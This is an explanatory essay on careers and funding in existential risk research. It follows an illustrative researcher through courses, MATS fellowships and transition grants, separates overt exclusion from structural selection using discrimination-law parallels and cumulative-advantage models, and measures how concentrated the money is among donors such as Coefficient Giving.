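# Funding Sources and Career Selection in Existential Risk Research

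## What is existential risk research, and how do people make careers in it?

Existential risk research is the study of threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field is small and young, and a few wealthy donors fund much of it. Many of its researchers entered through short courses, fellowships and personal grants. People inside and outside the field have wondered how much the money, and the personal connections that come with it, affect who gets ahead.

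### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. It classes a stolen car as personal and endurable, and a genocide as local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

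An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A conventional world war does not qualify, and neither does a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers risks of death or serious loss of well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity survives. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors never recovered. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) notes that definitions vary from author to author and reviews the writing on both kinds of risk as a single literature.

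In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that Bostrom's later work ties humanity's "potential" to technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. On that reading, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and want to separate the study of catastrophes from the question of what makes a future good. The definition matters in practice because it helps settle whose work belongs to the field.

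### From warnings to a field with its own jobs

Scientists warned of man-made catastrophe for decades before anyone could make a career of studying it as a general subject. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace these warnings back to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, some of whom established the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and its Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled "nuclear winter", in which soot from firestorms blocks out sunlight and harvests fail. Most of these people had already made their names in an established science when they gave their warnings.

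Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, because it treated existential threats as one category. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The early work was strongly influenced by transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. A second wave of researchers arrived with effective altruism. A third came more recently from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Researchers in the third wave pay more attention to how whole systems fail and are less attached to any one ethical theory. The waves overlap, and some scholars have belonged to more than one.

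Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. It took shape around 2009, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, a society for people who give away a significant part of their income. Effective altruists compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. They focused mostly on global poverty at first, but many later shifted their focus to the far future. Beard and Torres regard the money that followed, which supported existing institutes and helped to found new ones, as perhaps the movement's most significant contribution to existential risk research.

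That move rests on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly now. If future people count as much as living ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction is very valuable. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-end estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives if humanity never leaves Earth. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10<sup>10</sup> lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Many philosophers reject the first premise, holding that morality concerns people who exist or will exist, not those who merely might. Others accept that the conclusion follows but see it as a reason to distrust the theory.

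People can think extinction is worth preventing without being longtermists, since every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing it. Still, in a history that runs to 2020, Beard and Torres judged that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. This judgment is an informed impression rather than a count.

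### Who employs the researchers

The most visible employers are university centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Independent institutes do similar work, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI. Think tanks turn research into advice, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience does for the British government. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ people to study the dangers of their own models. Governments have entered the field more recently, with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

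Most of the research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, a concentration that Cremer and Kemp criticise as elitist. Newcomers from elsewhere must either move, which may require a visa, or work far from the people who do the hiring.

### One way in

Marta, an invented researcher, might enter existential risk research with a physics degree from Porto and a worry about AI. Others come from law, biology or philosophy, and some take an ordinary doctorate first. The steps are easiest to document for the route through AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

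Her first contact is a student group and then an online course from BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that trains people for this work. So far the choices are mostly her own, but donors pay for much of what she uses. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024) describes a two-year grant towards BlueDot's running costs. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, is now called Coefficient Giving. The course also begins to serve as a credential. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about twenty people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or events with a university group.

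Marta next applies for a fellowship at MATS, a twelve-week research programme in Berkeley and London in which each fellow works under an established researcher. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the mentors in each research stream rank the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and a matching process gives each successful applicant a single offer. Fellows receive $1,600 a week as well as housing and travel. To stay for a further six or twelve months, they need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and about 80 per cent of those who apply for the extension get it. Getting into the programme is harder. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for the summer of 2026.

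So the programme and its mentors decide. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash gifts of about $20.9 million for 2025, of which about $20 million came from Coefficient Giving and a closely linked foundation, Good Ventures. The same person can work for a funder and help make the decisions, since MATS also lists a Coefficient Giving programme officer among its mentors.

Fellows gain both skill and professional standing. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. When asked what had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Alumni who did well were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is a poor measure of how much the programme helps, though it is better evidence of the kinds of help that successful alumni believe they received.

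When the fellowship ends, Marta has a half-finished project and no job, so she applies for a short grant. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* run from $20,000 to $200,000 and go to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. The application takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot's staff look for evidence of "concrete recent action" and sometimes ask for an interview, a reference or an outside opinion before deciding. They expect weekly updates from people who receive a grant. The grant is not a salary or an employment contract, and if Marta finds a full-time role, she returns what is left. By late 2026, BlueDot had made 84 of these grants, worth $5.3 million in total, or about $63,000 each on average. It had also awarded 1,359 smaller grants, which its *Grants* page calls Rapid Grants.

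She could also apply directly to the larger funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *Career development and transition funding* pays for degrees, unpaid internships and months of independent study. Applicants submit a short written application and sometimes have an interview, and staff make the decision, though they may consult outside advisers. Several past recipients have careers much like Marta's. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft who took a BlueDot course, used a grant for a master's degree at University College London, interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and then joined the UK AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai received a grant for a few months of self-study, switched to an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and stayed on as an employee. Cai estimates that the move would have come several months later without the grant. Coefficient Giving picked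 these cases to illustrate its programme, so they show that people can follow this route but not how many drop out along the way.

Marta's fourth step is a temporary post, perhaps at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where a university panel chooses the candidate and an outside grant usually pays the salary. The Centre's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* offered twelve months' work on AI and biological risk to someone with a doctorate or equivalent. Senior posts can also be temporary, such as the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025), and so can publicly funded ones. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, pays for the programme behind the university's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026). According to *CSER Opportunity*, a notice by Nikol Bobokova, the funding for that post runs for exactly three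 years, to 31 July 2029.

If a researcher gets a contract with no end date, it will probably be with an AI company, a government body or a well-funded non-profit. Customers and investors fund the job at a company, taxpayers fund it in government, and donors fund it at a non-profit. Such a contract is less secure than tenure and only as durable as the organisation. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after nineteen years. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and declined in late 2023 to renew the remaining contracts. In that case the host department had the power to end people's jobs, whatever the donors may have wanted.

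### Where an ordinary academic career differs

Suppose Marta had become a historian. A department would have admitted her to a doctorate, which a public research council might have funded. Journal editors would have decided whether to publish her articles with the help of anonymous reviewers, and a committee in another department would have decided whether to hire her. A panel of academics would then have judged her grant proposals, awarding public money under published rules. Any of these bodies could have set back her career, but they consist largely of different people, and she could usually have tried elsewhere, for example by sending a rejected paper to another journal.

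Careers in existential risk research differ from those in a field like history only in degree, and the difference is greatest at the start. Historians also spend years on temporary contracts, a supervisor's letter matters a good deal, and in a narrow specialism the same dozen professors may serve as reviewers, panellists and referees. Private foundations fund plenty of ordinary scholarship too, and existential risk researchers who want university posts still have to satisfy journals and hiring committees. But BlueDot accepts policy work or organising as evidence of ability, and it generally declines to fund a master's degree or a doctorate, on the grounds that for most people these are not the most direct route. This gives a way in to people whom a department would turn away, and it means that mentors and grantmakers, rather than departments, make the first serious judgement of a newcomer.

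### Patronage and the next grant

This way of supporting research used to be called patronage. A donor chooses the recipients and can end the support at will. Galileo named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici in 1610 and became mathematician and philosopher to their court in Florence. Today's donors mostly leave the choice to grantmakers, who publish criteria and invite applications from strangers, so the modern form is much more open. But funders still have discretion over whom they support and for how long. Coefficient Giving reserves the right to change its career programme, and nobody is entitled to a second grant. Few people exercise this discretion relative to the sums involved. Coefficient Giving said in a 2026 hiring notice that its grantmakers each averaged more than $10 million in grants a year.

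Patronage has advantages for an unusual subject. A patron can decide in two weeks and can fund a question that no department regards as its own, as was the case with existential risk in 2005. It is hard to say how quickly public panels would have started funding it. A patron can provide these advantages without wanting anything in return beyond good work.

The combination of that discretion and short contracts makes researchers dependent. Applications for the MATS programme that starts in January 2027 closed in early September 2026, more than four months ahead. With lead times like that, someone on a twelve-month contract has to look for the next position, and have results to show, after seven or eight months.

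Suppose, for illustration, that a capable researcher has an 80 per cent chance of getting more funding each time hers runs out. If the decisions are independent, her chance of getting through four of them is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent. A colleague who faced only one such decision before getting a permanent post would have an 80 per cent chance. The decisions may well not be independent, though. If the same grantmaker makes all four, or if the people who make them ask one another for references, a researcher they think well of may be funded every time, while one they doubt may be rejected the first time and find nobody to give a second opinion.

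How much the risk of losing funding matters to a researcher depends on what other work she could do. Marta can write machine-learning code, so a software firm would probably hire her if the grants stopped. A philosopher who has spent six years on the ethics of human extinction has fewer job options.

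## How does overt exclusion differ from structural selection?

A researcher whose grant ends without another to follow may never learn why. A grantmaker may have disliked her last paper and told colleagues so, which would be overt exclusion. Or nobody may have thought badly of her, but the one suitable post was in Berkeley and her family was in Lisbon, which would be structural selection. The field loses a researcher in both cases, and a list of its remaining members would not show which had happened.

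Overt exclusion is an identifiable decision to deny a person funding, a post or a platform because of who they are or what they believe. The decision need not be public. Its only trace may be a private email, but someone with access to all the records could point to it. Structural selection occurs when rules, resources and networks change who advances, without anyone deciding to exclude a person.

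| | Overt exclusion | Structural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision to exclude? | Yes, at a particular time | No, only decisions about other things |
| Is there a decider? | Yes, a person or committee | No single one; whoever set the rules may have left years ago |
| Does the reason concern the person or their views? | Yes | No; it concerns a deadline, a place, a topic or a missing contact |
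| What evidence would show it? | Emails, minutes, testimony, or unequal treatment of matching applications | Pass rates for different groups at each step, and how they move when a rule changes |
| What would remedy it? | Reversing the decision or replacing the decider | Changing the rule or spreading the resources differently |

People who argue about funding can easily misunderstand each other if they don't distinguish overt exclusion from structural selection. A funder's deadlines and locations can reduce the number of people from some groups in the field. A critic may document this imbalance without finding any blacklisting, while the funder truthfully denies that it has ever blacklisted anyone.

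### The parallel in discrimination law

Lawyers have worked with a similar distinction for half a century. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the ban on racial discrimination in employment covers not only overt discrimination but also practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory ..." (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2017). British law calls this indirect discrimination. Under section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, an employer can discriminate by applying to everyone a rule that puts people of one sex or race, for instance, at a particular disadvantage. Acas, the public body that advises British workplaces, notes that such discrimination may be unintentional.

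The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes an employer who dismisses everyone under 5 feet 10 inches. This is indirect discrimination, because the rule never mentions sex but far more women than men lose their jobs. Discrimination against a woman is direct when the decision-maker's perception of her as a woman plays a part in her losing the job, whether or not the discrimination is intentional. A misogynist who adopted the height rule to get rid of women would therefore be discriminating indirectly, but on purpose. If a manager with an unconscious bias marked a woman down for being a woman and sincerely denied it, that would be direct discrimination without intent.

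Overt exclusion resembles direct discrimination, but also covers exclusion based on people's views. It includes the misogynist's height rule too, because someone adopted that rule to exclude people. Structural selection is broader than indirect discrimination because it can affect groups the law does not protect, such as philosophers or people who live far from California.

Philosophers disagree about whether indirect discrimination counts as discrimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Eidelson thinks it does not. If a worse effect on some group were enough to count, a state that failed to raise school budgets would be discriminating against every disadvantaged group whose children lost out as a result. Sophia Moreau regards indirect discrimination as a kind of negligence, in which the rule-maker fails to give other people's interests their proper weight.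 The term "structural selection" leaves this question open. It describes how a pattern arises, and the pattern may be harmless or even desirable.

### The replacement test

One way to tell overt exclusion from structural selection is to imagine replacing every decision-maker with a fair one while keeping the same rules, budgets, deadlines and contacts. A fair decision-maker here applies the stated criteria honestly and ignores everything else about the applicant, including whether the two of them agree. If the selection pattern disappears, the original decision-makers were responsible for it, but if it persists, the rules and resources are enough to produce it.

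Suppose a fund requires a reference from someone its staff already know. An applicant in Nairobi who has never met any of these people will fail, however fair the staff are. At another fund, which has an open call, the staff might quietly mark down anyone who has criticised the donor, a pattern that fair staff would end in the next round.

With fair decision-makers, most real disparities would probably shrink but not disappear. Suppose a group makes up half of the qualified applicants but gets 30 per cent of the grants, and would get 40 per cent if the decision-makers were fair. Half of the 20-point gap then comes from the decision-makers, and the other half from the conditions they work under.

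Anyone who uses the test has to say what stays fixed. If grantmakers rely on their friends for references, the test's user must decide whether removing the grantmakers also removes the friends or leaves them in the network. The philosopher Lily Hu raises a similar difficulty about sex discrimination. A boss dismisses a woman for refusing his advances. Whether he would have dismissed a man depends on whether one imagines the boss being attracted to that man.

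The test can also miss an individual case. A grantmaker may reject a critic out of spite even though the fund would have run out of money before reaching her application. Replacing that grantmaker with a fair one would not change her outcome, but she was still excluded. The test therefore suits patterns across many people better than single decisions. It also counts a rule as part of the structure even if someone wrote it to keep certain people out, so one has to ask separately who wrote the rules and why.

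### Small gaps over five steps

Structural selection can be strong even when two groups have similar chances at each step. Suppose both groups face five career steps, such as Marta's course, fellowship, transition grant, temporary post and lasting job. Members of the first group have a 90 per cent chance of passing each step, and members of the second have an 80 per cent chance. The chance of passing all five is then about 59 per cent for the first group (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and 33 per cent for the second (0.8<sup>5</sup>).

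| Steps passed | First group | Second group | First group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 900 | 800 | 53% |
| 2 | 810 | 640 | 56% |
| 3 | 729 | 512 | 59% |
| 4 | 656 | 410 | 62% |
| 5 | 590 | 328 | 64% |

The first group ends up as about 64 per cent of those who pass every step, though no single step moves its share by more than three percentage points. Only the ratio between the pass rates matters for these shares. A programme that accepts 4.5 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of the other changes the shares as much as one that accepts 90 and 80 per cent. MATS's acceptance rate is much closer to the lower figures.

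Gaps of this size are hard to detect. If 50 people from each group reach a step, about 45 from one group and 40 from the other should pass, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. A study would need about 200 people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the pass rates were 4.5 and 4 per cent instead, it would need about 25,000 from each.

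Such cases are also hard to challenge in law. For decades US employers have checked their hiring against federal guidelines that treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as a warning sign. In the example, the second group passes each step at 89 per cent of the first group's rate, so no step sets off the warning, even though its rate over the whole career is only 55 per cent of the first group's. Claimants must also identify a particular practice. According to the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), they have to establish that this practice specifically caused the disparity and offer evidence that an equally effective alternative would cause less of it. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* reports that the same opinion rejects disparate impact theory altogether. The Blog of the APA's *Towards a Conception of Systemic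 Discrimination* (2026) argues that most countries' discrimination laws target individual acts and perpetrators, and that this partly explains why lawyers lack a robust idea of systemic discrimination.

It is also impossible to tell from the pass rates alone what caused them. A prejudiced panel that turned away one in nine of the second group's otherwise successful candidates at each step would produce exactly these numbers, but so would a deadline that clashed with their exams or a real difference in ability.

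### How advantages build up

Cumulative advantage can also open a gap between people who start out the same, because early success brings resources that make later success more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) describes how initial advantages of training, position and resources bring further advantages, widening gaps until some opposing process slows them. The whole process is now commonly called the "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, but the name at first concerned credit. Merton tells of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who thought that his student S. K. Roy deserved 95 per cent of the credit for some experiments on rice. Roy had no doctorate, and Haldane expected others to conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it".

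The five steps can illustrate cumulative advantage within a single group. Suppose 2,000 equally able people apply for a first grant, and luck decides which half get it. If the winners then have a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the four remaining steps and the losers have an 80 per cent chance, the winners make up about 62 per cent of those who finish, even though nobody is prejudiced.

Merton worried most about early judgements. Schools and universities reward people who do well early, and some of those they judge ordinary come to believe it. A late developer from a rich family can stay in education until her ability shows, but one from a poor family may have to leave. Merton wrote that such outcomes "need not be intended" by the people who run the institutions. Nobody knows how many able people drop out this way, because talent that never developed leaves no record. Jonathan and Stephen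 Cole, whom Merton cites, found that five of thirty physicists with slow starts later became highly productive, but they had sampled only people who were still university physicists. A field that recruits through twelve-week fellowships probably gives early signs of ability more weight than physics does.

Another sociologist, Ralph Turner, asked in 1960 who controls upward mobility. In contest mobility, elite status is "the prize in an open contest" (quoted in Noël, 1962, *Sponsored and Contest Mobility in America and England*). In sponsored mobility, members of the established elite choose their successors for qualities they want to see. Turner compared this to a private club, where a candidate needs a member to sponsor them (cited in Friedman and Laurison, 2023, *A helping hand*). He thought American education was closer to a contest and English education closer to sponsorship.

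Noël objected that elites set the criteria in America too, and that the exam that sorted English children at eleven was itself a contest. On this view, the English rules were just more explicit. Mountford-Zimdars (2015), in *Contest and adjustment sponsorship in the selection of elites*, found that even Oxford's undergraduate admissions closely resembled a contest. Real systems mix contest and sponsorship. Anyone can apply to MATS, as in a contest, but its mentors choose among the applicants, as sponsors would. Ordinary academia has sponsors as well. Long and McGinnis (1985) write that a mentor may act as a student's employment agent.

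Sponsorship can put candidates at a disadvantage without anyone deciding to exclude them. A mentor may recommend one candidate for a post without ever having met another who is equally good. This would happen even if all mentors were fair, since they cannot recommend strangers.

In *Homo Academicus*, a study of French professors in the 1960s, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu examined what a sponsor's power consists of. He distinguished two kinds of standing, as Wacquant (1990) explains in *Sociology as Socioanalysis*. Intellectual capital is scientific prestige among peers, while academic capital is control over how a faculty reproduces itself, above all over access to posts. A professor could have much academic capital and little scientific reputation.

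In *Homo academicus and the analysis of intellectual fields*, Moreno Pestaña writes that patrons in Bourdieu's account kept their power by making the chance of a post real enough to attract candidates but too vague for any of them to be sure of it. The candidates waited and deferred to their patrons. Those who succeeded tended to understand how the system worked and to have the money or family support to wait, so a patron could thin out the rest without refusing anyone.

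A grantmaker in existential risk research has something like academic capital, and may have it without any publications. The comparison is limited, because BlueDot's published criteria and quick decisions leave applicants little room for vague hopes, although a string of short grants can leave them waiting again. Moreno Pestaña points out that Bourdieu's evidence came mostly from prestigious professors in Paris and includes little about people lower in the hierarchy.

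### Cases in between

Some ways of losing people fit neither definition neatly. One is a chilling effect, in which people withhold or soften their views because they expect a penalty, whether or not one would follow. Suppose a researcher deletes a paragraph critical of her funder. If the funder would have punished her, the prospect of overt exclusion silenced her without anyone deciding to exclude her. If the funder would have welcomed the criticism, she was mistaken. Fair staff at the foundation would help only if she knew about them and trusted them, so a chilling effect can outlast the people who caused it. Evidence of the effect has to come from her, because the funder's files would not record it.

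Homophily, the tendency to favour people like oneself, involves many decisions, few of which feel like exclusion to the person making them. *The Ontology of Discrimination* suggests that systematic discrimination needs no collective will, only many individual stances that converge. A mentor who marks strangers down because of their background, even unconsciously, is close to overt exclusion, and a fair mentor would not do it. Selection is structural when a mentor recommends three former students because she knows nobody else, since a fair mentor with the same contacts would recommend the same three.

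A funder's choice of topics can work like the height rule. A fund for technical work on AI will support few historians or ecologists, however fairly it treats them. Bourdieu argued in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* that scientists rely on taken-for-granted assumptions when they decide which problems are important and which methods are valid. The people who draw up a funder's list of topics may therefore not notice that they have made a choice. The effect is structural if the donor has fixed the list, because the list is then one of the rules. It is less clearly structural if a programme officer writes a new list each year, since a fair replacement might choose different topics. A funder who drops a topic to get rid of one awkward researcher has excluded her overtly. Choosing among existing researchers can shift a whole field, as the history of antiarrhythmic heart drugs suggests.

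People who never apply do not appear in rejection records. Merton noted that individuals select themselves while institutions select among them, and that the two processes interact. *The Graduate School Pipeline and First Generation Working Class Inequalities* (Hurst et al., 2023) cites a sample of US doctorate holders in which close to 40 per cent had parents with graduate degrees, although only about 14 per cent of the population has an advanced degree. It also cites research in which parents' education affected entry to doctoral programmes largely indirectly, for example through the type of college a student attended. Much of this effect would remain even if admissions panels were fair, because it occurs before they meet. But people may also decide not to apply because they have heard that a programme rejects people like them. If that is true, the programme's overt exclusion of a few applicants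 has also deterred many other people from applying.

### When merit and mission justify the pattern

A defender of the field can reasonably reply that the first group in the five-step example might simply be better at the work. Selection by quality and selection by privilege can produce identical numbers, and a field that tries to prevent catastrophes has good reason to want the best people. Private donors can add that they have a mission. A cancer charity has no obligation to fund astronomers, and a foundation that exists to prevent human extinction may reasonably prefer applicants who want to prevent it. Commitment may even be part of ability when the work is hard to supervise.

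A selection criterion can be defended on merit when it predicts good work and no equally good criterion would shut out fewer people. Discrimination law offers a usable standard for judging such a defence. In *Griggs*, the court allowed employers to rely on tests that were "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works* describes tests that would fail this standard because they required difficult reading comprehension for jobs that involved little or no reading. Height, however, might be a fair requirement for a firefighter. By the same reasoning, a fund for technical AI safety can require programming skills, but it would have a harder time defending a preference for people who already live in Berkeley.

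Even a valid criterion can pass on the effects of earlier luck. MATS alumni report that they gained research skills from the programme, so a grantmaker who prefers them may well be choosing the better researchers. Someone who narrowly missed a place may be a weaker candidate two years later because she missed it. The grantmaker has treated her fairly, but she may not have had a fair chance over her whole career.

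A funder cannot defend its choice of researchers by appealing to a shared mission when it measures quality by agreement with its own views. For example, a foundation's staff might believe that AI is by far the largest existential risk, and pay for research into which risks are largest. If one researcher concludes that nuclear war matters more, the staff might put this down to poor judgement and not renew her grant, even though she shares their mission and disagrees only on the question they paid her to investigate. After several such rounds, most of the researchers they fund will agree with them, and the staff can no longer treat that agreement as independent evidence that they were right.

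Grantmaking staff could ask whether they would have rated the same methods as highly if the result had gone the other way. This check is imperfect because a conclusion can be evidence of bad work, as when a paper concludes that no asteroid has ever hit the Earth. In software, a crash can show whose judgement was poor. Grantmakers in existential risk can't test estimates of extinction this way, so they have more reason to judge work by whether they agree with it, and less chance of finding out that this misled them. Readers of Cremer and Kemp's criticisms of the field argued over this difficulty.

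Over a career, agreement with those in power can also lead to real merit. *Career Advancement as Party Patronage* examines how people rose into China's administrative elite between 1949 and 1996. Those who joined the Communist Party young entered a career path that included sponsorship for adult education and a better chance of promotion, and this patronage blurred the distinction between politics and merit. By the time a promotion came up, the loyal candidate may have been the better educated one. A foundation has far less power than a ruling party, and its critics can seek money elsewhere if other funders exist. But if people who share a funder's views get the first fellowships, later panels can choose purely on skill and still favor people who share those views.

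## Who pays for the research, and how concentrated is the money?

A researcher who loses one funder can continue if another will support her. For most of the field's history, researchers had only a few funders to ask, and one of the largest closed within a year of opening.

### From single gifts to the fall of FTX

Single gifts paid for much of the early work. James Martin, a computing author and entrepreneur, endowed the new Oxford school where the Future of Humanity Institute began. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the young Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, and supported the Future of Humanity Institute. The cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin later backed a $25 million AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute.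 Cremer and Kemp list Musk's and Buterin's gifts to indicate where the field's money came from, but warn that their list is incomplete.

Open Philanthropy grew larger than these donors. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By Cremer and Kemp's count, it had given $196 million for work on AI risks by December 2021, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risk, about $332 million in total. Not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. The organisation committed more than that total, $352 million, to AI safety in August 2026 alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

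Much of the early money went into finding people. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that his organisation mainly funded training and young research centres because the field was so small. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time.

Tallinn gave on a smaller scale. He has provided most of the money for the grant rounds organised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019. These rounds came to $2 million in 2019, $5.4 million in 2020 and $19.4 million in 2021, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

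For most of 2022 the field seemed to have found another donor on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with colleagues that February, hoping to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in the first year. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. In November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably fail to honour many promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Lawyers for the bankrupt company also tried to recover money from recipients. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to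 return about $27 million.

Some grantees lost their funding within days for a reason unrelated to their work or opinions, so FTX's collapse may serve as a natural experiment. It shows how exposed people are when they depend on one donor. A Future Fund grant does not show that the recipient knew of the fraud, which FTX's professional investors also missed. It also does not show that the recipient would have failed without the money, since someone who could win that grant might have won another.

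Several smaller funders opened in 2023, including Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donors' money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds rose from $18 million in 2022 to about $33 million in 2023. None of these funders gave nearly as much as the Future Fund had hoped to give.

### How much each funder gives now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders of AI safety, including Manifund itself, with estimates of their giving as of 1 November 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses based on public information.

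| Funder | 2025, $m | Expected 2026, $m | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
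| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors who use its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Its predecessor's reserves and new donations |
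| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient's $409 million is about 72 per cent of the 2025 total. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 if one funder provides everything and 0.1 if ten funders provide equal amounts. For 2025 the index is about 0.54 (0.722<sup>2</sup> + 0.106<sup>2</sup> + 0.062<sup>2</sup> + ...), of which Coefficient's share contributes 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, which here is fewer than two. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18. Grants are not an ordinary market, but the number of alternatives also matters to a researcher looking for a second funder.

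In 2026, Coefficient's share is expected to be about 54 per cent and the index about 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. Coefficient's giving is expected to more than double, but everyone else's is expected to rise more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million. A good part of this change depends on the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for "AI resilience", its programme closest to this field. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62 per cent and the index 0.42.

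### How far the figures can be trusted

Coefficient Giving reports a lower figure for 2025 than Manifund does. It says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building that year, up from $168 million in 2024, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's $409 million combines $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which also covers risks other than AI. With $351 million instead, Coefficient's 2025 share is 69 per cent and the index is 0.50, so the choice of figure makes little difference.

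The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations for 2025, close to Manifund's figure. About $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere. The 2026 figures are less reliable. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it has since taken down. Manifund's $40 million projection for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is based on private communications, while the estimate in Trace, its separate grants database, is $25 million. Manifund says Trace's totals are best guesses for funders that do not report their giving.

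Some money is counted twice, such as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot then makes its own grants. Even removing BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons from the total entirely would raise Coefficient's expected share for 2026 only from 54 to 56 per cent.

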